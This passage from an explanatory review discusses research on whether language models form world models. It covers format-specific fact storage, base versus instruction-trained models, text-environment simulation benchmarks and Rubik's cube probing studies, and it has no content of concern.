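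This prediction failed in 47.9% of the 1,031 testable cases in the smaller model and in 50.3% of cases in the larger one. With a stricter standard for "reliably", the larger model's failure rate fell to 33.5%, though fewer cases qualified.

Part of the failure may only reflect that some formats are harder than others. Someone who half remembers a capital can often pick it from a list but not name it unprompted, and the results show the same asymmetry. When a model had first produced a fact, as in an open question, the fact appeared on time in most other formats in 40% to 90% of cases. When it had first recognised the fact, as in multiple choice, the range was 3% to 42%. A single store of facts, some held more weakly than others, could produce much of this pattern.

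Elhelo and colleagues therefore also looked for separate storage of the same fact in different formats. For each fact and format, they used a program to search OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 models for a small set of neurons and attention heads that the model needed for that combination but not for others. For official languages in the smallest model, switching off such a set reduced accuracy on its own combination by 29% to 89%, depending on the format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8%. Because the search was designed to find separate sets, the results show that such sets exist but don't rule out that the model also stores the fact elsewhere.

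Written reasoning can partly overcome the separation. In one model, switching off the components for a format reduced accuracy by 20% to 72% when the model answered at once, but only by 12% to 30% when it reasoned first. When reasoning, the model relied more on components associated with other formats.

This fits Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's speculation that general-purpose systems have at most local world models. It also follows from how training works. Next-token prediction rewards a model for producing the right capital in the kinds of sentence where capitals occur. If separate solutions predict those sentences as well as a shared one would, sharing doesn't lower the loss.

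### What a finished system cannot show

The most impressive language models are the least useful for judging next-token training on text. If one of them steered a humanoid robot through most of a series of household tasks, that would be weak evidence about what such training can do.

Its success does not show that Browning and LeCun are wrong to say language conveys the motion of objects poorly, because the frontier models of 2026 also learn from images, code, text written by other models, and rewards. The model could have learned about bodies and rooms from images, how to write control programs from code, and how to detect a failed step and try again from rewards. The result would show what this combination can do, but a model trained only on text might have done almost as well or failed at every task.

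Failures are just as hard to interpret. If a chatbot loses track of a story, it may never have learned to follow objects during pretraining, or later training may have weakened an ability it once had.

Open *base models*, which have not been through post-training, remove some of this uncertainty. Drożdż and Heilbron compared base versions of OLMo 2 with versions that had been through instruction training. Instruction training raised accuracy by up to 52 percentage points when models had to name the object's location. It did not improve their choice between continuations, and the smallest model's accuracy on that test fell from 88.5% to 78.0%. So in these models the ability to follow an object came from pretraining, while much of the ability to answer questions about it came later. Tehenan and colleagues tested only an instruction-trained model, so their results can't separate the effects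 of pretraining from those of instruction training.

A base model is still an imperfect test of learning from ordinary text. Pythia and OLMo 2 trained on some code, and recent web pages contain a growing amount of text written by language models.

Checkpoints help show when a model acquired an ability. An ability present at the end of pretraining can't have come from rewards the model received later. Of the 105 checkpoints of the smaller OLMo 3 model, 100 came from pretraining, two from the stages that followed it and three from post-training. Studies of general skills use checkpoints in the same way. But timing alone can't show which part of the training data was responsible, because code, encyclopedias and fiction are usually mixed throughout.

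Finding that out requires training the same network twice from scratch, once with code and once without, on the same number of tokens. The earlier work on code and object tracking did not fully meet this standard. One of the successful models had trained for longer because it received 500 billion additional tokens of code, and as many additional tokens of fiction might also have helped. Drożdż and Heilbron call for experiments with controlled data mixtures like this. The main drawback is cost, which limits such experiments to models far smaller than the frontier ones.

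### Predicting what happens next in a text world

The most direct test of whether language models can simulate a changing world has the same attribution problem. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used five environments that respond to typed actions: a household (ALFWorld), science experiments (SciWorld), a text adventure (TextWorld), an online shop (WebShop) and a set of software tools. A model had to predict the environment's reply, and whether the task was complete, from the history so far and the next action. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched exactly.

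| | Household | Science experiments | Text adventure | Online shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | 64.7% | 56.8% | 17.7% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | 77.0% | 73.1% | 49.1% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5, no examples | 35.1% | 13.1% | 9.2% | 46.1% |
| GPT-5, three examples | 67.1% | 49.4% | 44.3% | 65.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B after fine-tuning | 99.9% | 98.6% | 70.6% | 79.1% |

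The first four rows show what the commercial models could do without special training. The last row shows a small open model after *fine-tuning*, which here means further training on 40,000 recorded sessions from an environment (70,000 for the shop).

The gap between them does not measure how much world knowledge pretraining failed to provide. The rows compare different models, and the commercial ones had also been through post-training. An exact match also requires the environment's own wording. Three examples raised GPT-5's score on the text adventure from 9% to 44%. Most of that improvement probably came from learning how the game phrases its replies, since three examples can hardly teach a model how doors, keys and containers behave. Fine-tuning must have taught Qwen the phrasing too. On the software tools, no commercial model matched any reply exactly, while the fine-tuned Qwen matched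 49%.

Researchers could separate the contributions of pretraining and fine-tuning by also fine-tuning a copy of Qwen that starts from random weights. If pretraining taught the original model how households and experiments work, the original should need far fewer sessions than the copy. A scoring rule that accepted any correct description of the new state would also help.

The fine-tuned models could also simulate sequences of steps. Li and colleagues had various language-model agents attempt tasks in the simulated environments, then replayed the same actions in the real ones. They divided the success rate of these replays by the agents' success rate when acting directly in the real environment. A ratio of 1 means that actions chosen in the simulation succeed as often as actions chosen in the real environment. With Qwen as the simulator, the average ratio was 0.96 for the household, 0.91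 for the science experiments and 0.92 for the text adventure, but 0.67 for the shop.

The first condition explains why the shop is harder. No rule determines which products a search will return, so a model that hasn't seen the catalogue has to make them up. In the household, rules determine what happens when someone opens a drawer, and Li and colleagues also gave the simulator a full description of the starting state.

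### World models before reinforcement learning

A learned simulator can also be a good starting point for learning to act. The July 2026 version of *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues) reports that training a model to predict the environment before reinforcement learning brought a 15% gain on the science experiments.

In *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, Gupta, Leslie and colleagues (2025) tested in a more controlled setting whether a better internal representation predicts a larger gain. They trained transformers to solve Rubik's cubes, both the standard size and the smaller 2×2×2. Given the colours of a scrambled cube, the model had to produce the shortest solution one move at a time. The sequence did not include the colours after each move, so the model had to work them out internally.

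Some models first learned to predict the colour of every square after a series of random moves. Linear probes read the cube's state more accurately from these models' activations. When the researchers edited the activations to encode a different state, these models also more often chose a move that suited the new state.

Gupta and colleagues then varied only the amount of this extra training across 41 models for each cube size. All the models received the same training on solutions, followed by the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded each attempt that solved the cube. The more accurately a probe could read the cube from a model before reinforcement learning, the more that model gained from reinforcement learning. The correlation was 0.80 for the small cube and 0.35 for the ordinary one. Leaving out the models with the least accurate representations raised these figures to 0.94 and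 0.84, so the high correlation for the ordinary cube depends on excluding those models. The researchers excluded them partly because, on the small cube, they solved too few cubes to earn rewards they could learn from.

The models with better representations had also trained for longer, which could have helped them in other ways. Another experiment partly controls for this by holding the total amount of data for the first two stages constant. With long training, the models did best when about an eighth of that data was for predicting colours and the rest was for solving the cube. Up to that share, practice at predicting the cube's state helped more than the same amount of additional practice at solving it.

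These networks learned the state because the researchers trained them to predict it directly, so the study doesn't show that next-token training on text would produce an equally good representation. But it suggests that the contributions of pretraining and reinforcement learning don't simply add up. Two models could receive identical rewards and end up with very different abilities because one started with a better representation of the cube.
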